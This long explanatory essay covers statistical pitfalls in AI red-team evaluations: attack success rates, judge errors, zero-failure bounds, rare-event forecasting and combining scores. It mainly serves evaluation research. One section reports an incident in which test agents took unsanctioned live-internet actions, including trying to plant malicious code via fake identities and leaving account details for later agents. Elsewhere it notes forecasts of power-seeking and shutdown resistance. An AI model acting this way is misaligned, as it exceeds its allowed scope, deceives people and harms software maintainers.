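Testers often report the results of adversarial testing, or red teaming, as an attack success rate. This is the share of test goals for which a judge (a person or a program) finds that an attack succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name is misleading, because the rate usually counts goals, not attacks. If the goal is to get help with a phishing website and one of the tester's 50 attempts works, many studies count one success out of one.

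Chouldechova and colleagues treat the reported rate as an estimate of a quantity they call the attack success probability. To define this quantity, the evaluator has to state what counts as success, which goals attackers have, how common each goal is, and what resources and information attackers can use. The evaluator also has to state how attempts at the same goal combine into one result.

They give two conditions that together justify comparing two rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two estimands are worth comparing for the claim in question. The second, measurement validity, is that the reported rates measure those estimands well.

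Their main example of incoherence is a 2023 study in which Huang and colleagues compared two ways of attacking a Llama 2 chat model, here called methods A and B. Method A had a success rate of 0.89 and B had 0.31, so they concluded that A was more effective. For method A, however, they collected 392 replies to each prompt and judged the one that a scoring model picked as most promising, while for method B they judged a single reply. As with system X, a prompt that yields a harmful reply 1% of the time would count as a success about 98% of the time if researchers judged the best of 392 replies.

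Method A may still be the better attack, but these two numbers can't show it. A fairer test would give method B 392 attempts per prompt too.

In their own experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 replies to each of 100 prompts under a range of settings that make a model's word choice more or less random. The average single-attempt rate stayed near 0.2, except at the most random settings. But the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 attempts rose as the settings became more random. Many prompts had become less likely to succeed, while others had gone from practically no chance of success to a small one. An evaluator looking only at the average would have missed that the model had in effect become less like system Y and more like system X.

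Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar problem in a study by Chu and colleagues, which compared 17 attack methods with a baseline of sending the plain request. The attack methods had about 50 attempts each, and the baseline had one. On Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in the study, the published success rate was 31% for the baseline and 88% for the best attack method. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each plain request 50 times, at a setting that made the model's responses very random, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. They could not use the same judge as the original study, so the 83% and 88% are only roughly comparable, but much of the apparent advantage of the attack methods may have come from the extra attempts.

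The same label can refer to different rates. Some researchers use "Top-1" for the share of goals on which at least one variant of an attack succeeds, while others use it for the success rate of the single best variant. If two variants each succeed on 30% of goals, with no overlap, the first rate is 60% and the second is 30%.

Picking the best variant also inflates its score if the evaluator reports the score on the same prompts used to pick the variant. With ten equally good variants, each with a true success rate of 20%, the best result on a set of 50 prompts would typically be about 29% by luck. On a fresh set of prompts, the chosen variant would score around 20%.

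Comparisons between types of harm can mislead in a related way, since a model may comply more often in one category only because the test's requests there are milder. The comparison makes more sense if the prompts in each category are a sample of what users send. The results then reflect how the model responds in actual use, though they still don't show that it is inherently weaker in one area.

### Prompts and judges

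Even when two studies estimate comparable quantities, their measurements can be wrong if the test prompts do not represent the goals in the definition, or if the judge's verdicts do not match the definition of success.

Chu and colleagues wrote 160 prompts, ten for each of 16 kinds of content that AI companies' policies prohibit. Even without an attack, these prompts succeeded between 31% and 52% of the time, depending on the model, and over 80% of the time in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found that many were harmless. One was a question about how the subscription model of adult websites works, which the policies don't forbid on any reasonable reading.

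They then checked the ten prompts on political activities against the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force at the time. They judged that complying would clearly break the policy for one prompt, would be borderline for seven, and would be clearly acceptable for two. A common fault was that prompts asked whether a model *can* do something forbidden. A model that says it can produce campaign materials and asks for more details hasn't produced any. Llama 3 refused the one prompt that was clearly against the policy. A high success rate on this set would therefore be weak evidence that a model helps with prohibited political work.

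Judges introduce errors of their own. Let α be the true share of replies that are harmful, TPR the share of harmful replies that the judge flags, and FPR the share of harmless replies that it flags by mistake. With one reply per prompt, the expected attack success rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to two equally safe systems, each with a true rate of 0.5, and a judge that is right about 80% of replies from either one. The systems' expected scores are 0.60 and 0.46. The judge's error rates in the table follow from those figures.

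| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| True share of harmful replies | 50% | 50% |
| Harmful replies that the judge flags | 90% | 76% |
| Harmless replies that the judge flags | 30% | 16% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected attack success rate | 0.60 | 0.46 |

Reporting the judge's accuracy, even separately for each system, would not have revealed the problem. The evaluator needs both error rates for each system, which requires people to label a sample of its replies. With these rates, the evaluator can reverse the formula:

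α = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5 for the first system, and also 0.5 for the second. The correction is only as accurate as the labels, and it becomes unstable when the judge flags harmful and harmless replies at nearly the same rate.

Real judges do treat systems differently. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which judges often misclassified Claude 2.1's distinctive safe behavior as harmful. In the same study, a rule-based judge scored one attack at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a language-model judge scored it at 64% and 36%, reversing the order.

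False alarms inflate a score much more when each prompt is attempted many times. A judge might wrongly flag 1% of the replies from a system that never produces a harmful one. If the judge's mistakes are independent, 98% of prompts will have at least one flagged reply in 392 attempts, giving this harmless system about the same score as system X. Anyone who counts a goal as achieved after one success in many attempts should have someone read the replies that decided the result.

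### What a test without failures can show

Evaluators of severe harms often hope to find no failures. If a system fails at rate *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests find no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When the tests find none, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, approximately 3/*n*. No failures in 1,000 tests therefore gives an upper bound of about 0.3%.

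In a million similar uses, a rate of 0.3% would produce about 3,000 failures. The true number could be much lower or even zero, but the test can't rule out 3,000 at this level of confidence.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this old statistical result to safety benchmarks such as AdvBench, which has 520 prompts. Kaur calculates how often a test of that size would miss a real problem, and how many tests would reduce that chance to 5%.

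| True failure rate | Chance that 520 tests find no failure | Tests needed to reduce the chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | About 300,000 |

Kaur examined eight widely used benchmarks, the largest of which had 2,100 prompts. Seven were large enough to test reliably for failures that occur once in 100 attempts, but none were large enough for failures that occur once in 1,000. Kaur concludes that benchmarks are useful for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

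A run of tests without a failure should change an evaluator's mind less when the possible failure rates are lower. Suppose an evaluator thinks a system's failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. After 520 tests without a failure, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it falls only to about 44%.

For the rarer harm, a single failure would raise the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 61%, which makes it stronger evidence than a clean result. It would also prove that the system can fail in this way, which clean results can never rule out.

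As Kaur acknowledges, the harm rates in these comparisons are assumptions, because companies publish few real rates. This makes it hard to say which actual harms are too rare for a benchmark to detect.

### How many independent trials were there?

The upper bound depends on the number of independent tests, and this is often smaller than the number of prompts. Benchmark authors may write 25 variants of one template, and a system that refuses the first will often refuse the rest. Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect,

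1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of prompts per group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 1,000 prompts carry about as much information as 294 independent ones. The upper bound rises from 0.3% to roughly 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million uses. Kaur cautions that this adjustment is approximate and recommends modelling the correlation directly.

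Repeated samples from the same prompt raise the same issue. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts, or 1.2%, with a 95% interval of about 0.3% to 3.1%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. If one bad response was enough for a prompt to count, there were between 4 and 20 bad responses, so the rate per response was between 0.24% and 1.2%. Users receive responses, so the rate per response is more relevant to claims about deployment, but the report doesn't give enough information to calculate it.

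In adaptive red teaming, an expert uses each reply to plan the next attempt. Kaur argues that 100 such attempts by one expert count as one trial, a campaign, rather than 100 trials. A second trial would need a fresh start, for example by another expert who has not seen the first one's notes.

One campaign can still be as informative as thousands of fixed prompts. In Kaur's illustration, a team succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new model, the probability that the model is dangerous falls from 50% to 10%. If the team instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, its failure would lower the probability only to 40%. To interpret a failed campaign, the evaluator needs to know how often the team succeeds against each kind of model.

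The first rate can come from a trial on a model known to have the dangerous behaviour, though a new model that recognises the test may be harder to catch. The second rate is harder to estimate, because someone has to establish that a model really is acceptable. Kaur's numbers are invented to show the logic.

### Forecasting what happens after release

Developers run hundreds or thousands of test prompts and then release a model that may answer billions of queries. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that behaviour testers had almost no chance of seeing will occur noticeably often after release. If each query independently has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a particular failure, a deployment of a million queries has a 63% chance of at least one such failure.

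Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a method at Anthropic for predicting such failures from small tests. For each query, they estimate the elicitation probability, the chance that a reply shows the unwanted behaviour. Two queries with elicitation probabilities of 1% and 0.001% will usually both pass a single test, but the difference between those probabilities can help predict how the model might behave on a larger set of queries.

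They forecast three quantities:

- worst-query risk, the highest elicitation probability among all the queries in a deployment;
- behaviour frequency, the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold;
- aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure if each query receives one reply.

Aggregate risk is the rate per deployment. It extends the formula for repeated attempts to queries with different probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ:

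1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

The forecasts rely on a pattern among the riskiest queries, where −ln *p* shrinks by about the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Jones and colleagues fit this pattern to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries. In the invented example below, the factor is 0.75.

| Number of queries | −ln *p* for the riskiest query | Its elicitation probability |
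|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (tested) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2% |

To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these to predict the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most experiments they measured the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, or a revealing keyword in it, because they could calculate this without generating many replies.

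The new method predicted the worst-query risk to within a factor of ten 72% of the time. For misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, this rose to 86%. The average error was still about 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the test queries had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they may lead a developer to release a model too early.

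Forecasts of aggregate risk from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku used repeated sampling and counted any reply that contained a keyword, which is closer to the behaviour of interest. In that experiment, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the riskiest query would have more than a 50% chance of producing such a reply.

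Jones and colleagues also applied the method to misaligned actions, such as seeking power or resisting shutdown. They gave a model different standing instructions and measured its answers to multiple-choice questions. They then forecast how many instructions would lead it to choose the misaligned option. Their forecasts were off by about one order of magnitude, compared with four for the simpler method. They caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

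The method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same population, which is a strong assumption for attackers because they change their approach when something fails. The test also has to include some of the rare, high-risk queries. A test of 100 random prompts has a 37% chance of missing all of system Y's weak prompts, and every measured probability would then be zero. The simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests, so nobody has checked whether the pattern continues to billions of queries.

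Newer methods try to estimate very small probabilities more directly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers failures with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, for which ordinary sampling would require too many samples. It splits a rare event into a sequence of less rare steps and multiplies their probabilities. For example, if each of six steps has a 10% chance of happening once the previous one has happened, the full event has a probability of one in a million, but an evaluator can study each step with a manageable sample.

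*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that periodically shifts the sampling budget towards unfinished replies that seem more likely to end in the failure. The method identifies these replies using signals from the model's internal computation. The paper reports more efficient and reliable estimates than direct sampling on safety-related tasks. An outside evaluator without access to those signals could not use the method in this form.

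A precise estimate for the test prompts still doesn't give the rate for real users. Kaur compared the prompts in two popular benchmarks with about 9,000 real conversations. On a measure based on shared words, benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other and only 0.057 to the real queries. The difference is partly intentional, because the benchmarks imitate attackers and most users aren't attackers. Kaur notes that no large public collection of real attacks seems to exist, so it is also unclear how well the benchmarks represent real attacks.

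### Nineteen actions in ten runs

An incident at UK AISI shows how much the choice of unit matters for agents. In July 2026, the institute gave seven models a hacking challenge on simulated networks, with access to the open internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute has found no evidence of real-world harm.

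Two of the actions came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, so the remaining nine runs must have been its own.

| What is counted | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | All seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 43 | 35 | 122 |
| Runs with an unsanctioned action | 9 (21%) | 1 (3%) | 10 (8%) |
| Unsanctioned actions | 17 | 2 | 19 |
| Unsanctioned actions per run | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.16 |

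The rate of 0.16 is the average number of unsanctioned actions per run. Fewer than 16% of runs went wrong, since some contained several of these actions. To calculate the share of all actions that were unsanctioned, the evaluator would need the total number of actions in all 122 runs, which probably included a great many harmless commands.

The count of actions also depends on how investigators separate one action from the next, for example whether creating three fake identities is one action or three. It depends too on what kinds of action they include. The institute's summary describes the actions as targeting real people and organisations, but its technical report, as the software developer Simon Willison quotes it, describes 19 instances "including cases that targeted real people and organisations", which suggests that some did not.

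Counting runs avoids having to decide what counts as one action, but the runs were not independent. AISI found that most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent. One agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. The usual 95% interval for 10 of 122 runs is about 4% to 15%, but it assumes the runs are independent, so it probably understates the uncertainty.

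The best unit depends on the decision. A security team cleaning up afterwards needs a list of all 19 actions and their severity. An evaluator deciding whether to leave one agent unattended needs the rate per run. Someone deciding whether to approve the entire test needs the chance that at least one run goes wrong, which would be 71% for 122 runs if each had an independent 1% chance of going wrong.

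None of these rates describes ordinary use. AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the permitted scope. The agents also had no specific instruction to avoid deceiving people. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. To get a rate for its customers, a developer would need to test the released product, with its filters on, using the kinds of tasks that customers set.

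## When can results be combined into one score?

An evaluator who counts prompts, runs and actions separately ends up with several rates, but someone choosing between systems usually wants a single figure. The rule that produces this figure can decide the choice. Suppose an evaluator tests three systems for leaking private data, helping with fraud and helping with weapons, and finds these invented failure rates:

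| System | Private data | Fraud | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Q | 1% | 2% | 15% |
| R | 6% | 6% | 1% |

Each system comes out best under at least one common rule.

| Rule | P | Q | R | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the three rates | 5% | 6% | 4.3% | R |
| Worst category | 5% | 15% | 6% | P |
| Index weighted by use (60%, 30%, 10%) | 5% | 2.7% | 5.5% | Q |
| Index weighted by harm (10%, 10%, 80%) | 5% | 12.3% | 2% | R |
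| Average place in the three rankings | 2 | 1.67 | 2.33 | Q |

A plain mean gives a percentage point the same weight in every category, so R's good result on weapons can make up for its poor results elsewhere. The worst-case rule uses only a model's worst category. This suits harms that nothing can offset, but it means P would keep its score of 5% even if it stopped leaking data altogether.

A weighted index makes the trade-off between categories explicit. Weighting categories by use shows how often a typical request goes wrong. The harm weights count one point on weapons as much as eight points on fraud, and the evaluator has to justify that ratio.

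A ranking needs no such number, because it ignores the size of the gaps between systems. Q comes last on weapons whether it fails 6% of the tests or 60%. A system's place also depends on which other systems are included. If two more systems are added and each fails 8% of the tests in every category, Q drops to fifth on weapons and its average place worsens to 2.33. P then leads with an average of 2, although the results for P, Q and R have not changed.

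Evaluators can also fit a latent-ability model, which uses all the results to estimate each system's level of one underlying ability. In doing so, they assume that this ability exists and that results rise with it along a curve of known shape.

### Four kinds of scale

Some of these calculations are meaningless for some kinds of numbers. Perrier uses a classification from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, which sorts scales by which changes to the numbers preserve their meaning.

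| Scale | Changes that preserve the meaning | What one can calculate | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any relabelling that keeps different things different | Counts, the most common value | The type of network a model uses |
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Also ranks and medians | A place on a leaderboard |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant | Also differences and means | An estimated ability with an arbitrary zero |
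| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive number | Also ratios, such as "twice as much" | Energy use or training time |

Evaluators often average severity grades, even though the grades are ordinal and so only rank faults. Agent C from the earlier example read a file it didn't need in 10 of 100 runs, and agent D deleted a database in 2 of 100. If the evaluator grades these faults 1 and 3, C has the worse average, 0.10 against 0.06. If the grades are 1 and 10, D has the worse average, 0.20 against 0.10. Both sets of grades rank the deletion as worse, so the ranking gives no reason to prefer either set. To justify an average, the evaluator needs to know how much worse the deletion is, for example by comparing the hours needed to repair each fault.

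A failure rate is on a ratio scale, since 0% means no failures and 10% is twice 5%. But this is true only of the score, not of the ability it is meant to measure. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI progress, points out that someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is not 50% better at maths than someone who gets 4. The person with 6 is probably better, so scores can rank ability, but the gap between two scores doesn't measure the gap in ability.

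Sometimes the results don't even determine which system is better. Perrier notes that a single scale of capability might not exist when one system is better than another at some tasks and worse at others. Systems Q and R are an example, and ranking them requires a judgement about which category matters more.

### How a total can reverse a comparison

A combined score can mislead even when one system is better in every category. Suppose evaluators test two systems on 1,000 prompts each, but with different mixes of ordinary and adversarial prompts.

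| | Ordinary prompts | Adversarial prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures of System A | 1 of 100 (1%) | 180 of 900 (20%) | 181 of 1,000 (18.1%) |
| Failures of System B | 18 of 900 (2%) | 25 of 100 (25%) | 43 of 1,000 (4.3%) |

System A fails less often on both kinds of prompt, yet its overall failure rate is more than four times as high. This is Simpson's paradox, and it arises because nine-tenths of A's prompts were adversarial and both systems fail far more often on adversarial prompts.

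The evaluator can fix this by applying the same mix to both systems. With 90% ordinary prompts, A would fail 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9% of the time and B 4.3%. With 90% adversarial prompts, the rates would be 18.1% and 22.7%. A fails less often under every shared mix, so the evaluator can rank the two systems without knowing which mix is realistic.

That changes if each system is better on a different type of prompt. If A failed on 30% of adversarial prompts instead of 20%, it would have the lower overall failure rate only if more than five-sixths of the prompts were ordinary. The evaluator would then have to find out what share of users' prompts are ordinary, or report the two rates separately.

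The pooled rates are still useful for planning. If A's customers really do include far more attackers, its operator should expect failures on about 18% of requests, but would be wrong to expect an improvement from switching to B.

### Results for separate groups

Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* that aggregate scores make it hard to predict how a system will do in a particular situation. Their main example comes from *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested systems that classify faces as male or female. One system was right 90% of the time overall, but it misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

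Evaluators call this kind of breakdown disaggregated testing. *Gender Shades* broke results down by gender and skin tone together. Separate results for women and for darker-skinned people would each have averaged the worst-served group, darker-skinned women, with a better-served one. As with the maze program, the overall score also depended on the test set. The same system would have scored 99.2% on a test set containing only lighter-skinned men.

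Breakdowns can also show how a system gets its results. Burnell and colleagues describe an image classifier that seemed excellent at recognising ships and horses until researchers examined individual images and found that it had learned to use backgrounds and watermarks, which would not help it elsewhere. Another AI system outperformed six radiologists overall at breast cancer screening but missed several cancers that all six had found. A hospital that saw this breakdown might use both the system and radiologists, rather than replace the radiologists because of the overall result.

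The same paper criticises averages over unrelated tasks. BIG-Bench has more than 200 tasks, and a simple average gives understanding sports the same weight as causal reasoning, which few evaluators would choose deliberately.

Burnell and colleagues would keep aggregates, which they accept are useful for a quick view and simple comparisons. They ask evaluators to explain how they combined the results, add breakdowns by features likely to affect performance, and release results for each item. They admit that labelling every item takes a lot of work and that small groups can produce false patterns.

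### The statistical cost of finer categories

The standard error of a failure rate, which measures how much the rate would typically vary from one sample to another, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*),

where *p* is the failure rate and *n* the number of independent cases. For a rate of 5%, it is about 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 cases and 3.1 points with 50. An evaluator who divides 1,000 cases into 20 equal categories therefore gets 20 results, each more than four times as uncertain as the total.

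Suppose the true failure rate is 5% in all 20 categories, and each category has 50 independent tests. The chance that at least one category will have no failures is 80%, and the chance that at least one will have an observed failure rate of 12% or more is 54%. A reader would naturally mistake these chance results for a strength and a weakness of the system. Burnell and colleagues recommend both naming the important categories before looking at the data and correcting for the number of comparisons.

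Fine categories also make real differences harder to detect, because each category contains fewer cases. If one system fails 5% of the time and another 8%, the 3-point difference is about 2.7 standard errors with 1,000 cases per system, which is fairly strong evidence. In a category with 50 cases per system, the same difference is only 0.6 standard errors. One system could therefore be worse in every category without the evaluator being able to show it in any single category.

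Collecting more data solves this problem, but giving each of the 20 categories the precision of the original total would take 20,000 cases. A hierarchical model offers a cheaper compromise. It assumes that the categories' true rates differ but cluster around a common average, and it moves each category's estimate towards that average. In a simple version,

estimate = *w* × (category's rate) + (1 − *w*) × (overall rate), with *w* = τ² / (τ² + *s*²).

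Here *s* is the standard error of the category's rate and τ is the typical spread of the true rates. If the spread is 2 points and a category has 50 cases, *w* is about 0.29. An observed rate of 12% then becomes an estimate of about 7%, and an observed rate of zero becomes about 3.5%. With 1,000 cases, *w* would be about 0.89, and the 12% would fall only to about 11%. The less data a category has, the more its estimate depends on the other categories.

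In this example, borrowing reduces the uncertainty for a small category from 3.1 points to about 1.7. The improvement depends on the categories resembling each other. If a system handles weapons requests much worse than everything else, the model will pull the failure rate for weapons down towards the average and make the system look safer than it is. An evaluator can keep such a category out of the pool, or report its raw rate next to the adjusted one. The evaluator also has to estimate the spread τ from the data, and a handful of categories is too few to estimate it precisely.

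### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Combining whole benchmarks is harder than combining categories of one test, because benchmarks differ in difficulty and few models have been tested on all of them. The research organisation Epoch AI handles this with a latent-ability model, which is the basis of its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, using 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible scores. Averaging each model's available scores would have favoured models tested mainly on easy benchmarks.

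Ho and colleagues instead assume that the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* follows the kind of S-shaped curve that Zhou and colleagues fitted for single abilities:

score = 1 / (1 + e^{−α_b(C_m − D_b)}),

where C_m stands for how capable the model is, D_b for how hard the benchmark is, and α_b for the slope of the curve. Zhou and colleagues had a language model rate what each item demands, whereas Ho and colleagues infer everything from the scores, by searching for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that fit best together. Models that have taken two benchmarks provide the link between them. If such models typically score 80% on one and 30% on the other, the method will treat the benchmark with the lower scores as harder, and can then place a model that took only that benchmark.

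Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows what the slope does by comparing WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score of a model with an ECI of 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score of a model with an ECI of 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

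A 10-point gain on the capability index corresponds to a gain of 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. Someone who compared only the raw gains would conclude that the model had improved much more at ARC-AGI's visual puzzles, but on the index both gains reflect the same change in capability.

Epoch AI now calculates a range of plausible values for each model and publishes a 90% interval. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, since scores near the ends of the curve provide little information about capability. The current version also uses a hierarchical model for the benchmarks' slopes and noise, but it does not pull the models' capabilities towards a common average.

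### What an index score means

The zero and the unit of the index are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. In the original paper, GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65. Epoch AI has since rescaled the index so that GPT-5 is at 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130, which doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

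Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that these distances come from the curve assumed to relate capability to benchmark scores. On a standard logistic curve, going from 27% to 50% takes one unit of capability and going from 50% to 88% takes two, but other curves can fit the scores just as well and would give different distances. If each benchmark could have a differently shaped curve, the data would determine only the order of the models.

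The choice of curve probably matters little for the broad picture. According to the essay, models' ECI values have a correlation of about 0.97 with their ranks, and other curves would probably change mainly the fine detail. The more serious concern it raises is that people design new benchmarks to separate the current models. If those benchmarks became more sensitive over narrower ranges of ability, a slowdown in AI progress could look like steady growth, and the method can distinguish the two only through its assumption about the curve.

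Ho and colleagues also say that one number can't capture everything a model can do. They used one for simplicity, then checked how well it predicts scores. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounts for about 81% of the variation on average. Some of the errors follow a pattern. Claude models score higher than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and lower on GeoBench, which involves images. A separate analysis of much the same data, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, found one large component in the scores and a second, of borderline significance, associated with strength in agentic tasks and weakness in vision and maths.

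A single score is easier to justify when benchmarks rank models in a similar order. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, but warns that the figure depends heavily on which models are sampled. Models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test, which raises the correlation even if current models have quite different strengths.

A specialised model can get a low ECI while being very capable in its field. This matters for safety because the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a separate cyber index with 34 additional benchmarks, and separate scores for maths and software engineering. A model that scores 160 for maths and 155 overall is better at maths benchmarks than at the rest. These scores can't show whether AI is improving faster at maths than at software engineering,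 because Epoch AI scales each to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

### Splitting a benchmark in two

The index also depends on how designers group questions into benchmarks. The method uses one average score per benchmark, so, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge, arbitrarily splitting a benchmark into two of similar difficulty would make it count about twice as much.

Splitting a benchmark in two can change a model's mean score even if its performance stays the same. For example, a model that scores 80% on a coding benchmark and 40% on a maths benchmark has a mean of 60%. If evaluators split the coding benchmark in two and the model scores 80% on each part, its mean rises to 67%.

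Ho and colleagues would like to fit the statistical model to individual questions, but many benchmarks publish only averages. Epoch AI's current method takes one score for each AI model on each benchmark, so the problem presumably remains. Counting questions instead would remove this fault but introduce another choice of weights, since a benchmark with 16,000 questions would outweigh one with 50 unless someone adjusted the weights.

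### An average or a rating?

Ratings, like those used in chess, are another way to combine a competitor's results. Imajuku, Horie and colleagues (2025) had to choose between a rating and an average for *ALE-Bench*, a benchmark built from 40 past programming contests run by the Japanese company AtCoder. The contests set problems, such as planning delivery routes, for which nobody can compute the perfect answer. For each problem, a system receives a "performance" score, usually between 0 and 3,500, based on where it would have placed among the human participants.

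AtCoder gives its human competitors an overall rating based on these scores. It designed the rating to encourage risky strategies and to discourage people from submitting only when they expect to do well. Imajuku and colleagues recommend the plain average for AI systems, because one exceptional result can inflate a rating. They add that a rating adds little to the average, because every AI system takes the same fixed set of problems.

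Their results for models available in 2025 show how much the choice matters.

| | Average performance | Rating | Problems with a performance of at least 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3-high | 1,044 | 1,456 | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 832 | 1,373 | 5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 833 | 1,197 | 0% |
| Human average | 1,260 | 1,414 | 23.8% |

o3-high has a slightly higher rating than the average human competitor but a much lower average performance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same average performance, but their ratings differ by 176 points. A few very good results probably explain much of that gap.

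Imajuku and colleagues argue convincingly for using the average to measure general proficiency. A company that can try a system on many problems and keep only the best solutions might reasonably care more about the system's highest scores. Someone assessing a dangerous ability might too, since an attacker can choose the target that suits the system.

### Measurement trees

*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), suggests publishing the parts of a score together with the total, in what it calls a measurement tree. The individual observations are its leaves, and each node above them summarises the nodes below it by a stated rule, such as a mean or a maximum. Readers can trace a surprising score from the top of the tree down to the data.

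One of their examples has four observations with the values 1, 3, 2 and 2. If the evaluator pairs them in that order and takes means, both pairs and the top level score 2. If the evaluator takes the maximum throughout, the top level scores 3. Changing the grouping also changes the result. If the 1 is in its own group and the other three values are in another, the group means are 1 and 2.33, and the top-level mean falls to 1.67. The split benchmark has the same problem, but here a reader can see the grouping and dispute it.

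Greenberg and colleagues also rank one tree above another of the same design only if the first does at least as well at every node. If each of two systems is better at some node, neither ranks above the other, which seems right for systems like Q and R.

They tried the method on three systems in the pilot of a large-scale evaluation. One system planned trips, one summarised television programmes without spoilers, and one planned meals. In the pilot, 19 people used the systems normally, 51 tried to make them fail, and experts annotated 196 sessions. Each tree produced a final score from 0 to 10 for the risk that the system was not valid and reliable. This was the highest of the scores from three kinds of test.

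The meal planner scored 6.30 in scripted tests, 3.39 in adversarial tests and 2.80 in normal use. Its overall score was the highest of the three, 6.30, whereas a mean would have given about 4.2. Greenberg and colleagues note that the high scores came from small samples and passed unchanged to the top of the tree. They suggest several possible explanations for the gap, including that users missed faults the annotators spotted and that the scripted prompts didn't reflect how people plan meals.

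The maximum of several noisy results tends to be too high, for the same reason that the score of the best of several attack variants does. If three kinds of test each had a true score of 4 and a standard error of 1, their maximum would average about 4.8. Greenberg and colleagues have not yet built uncertainty into the trees and advise against using the pilot to rank models. A developer can still use the tree to see where the 6.30 came from, and repeat the scripted tests with more cases before redesigning the meal planner.

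### What a single score is good for

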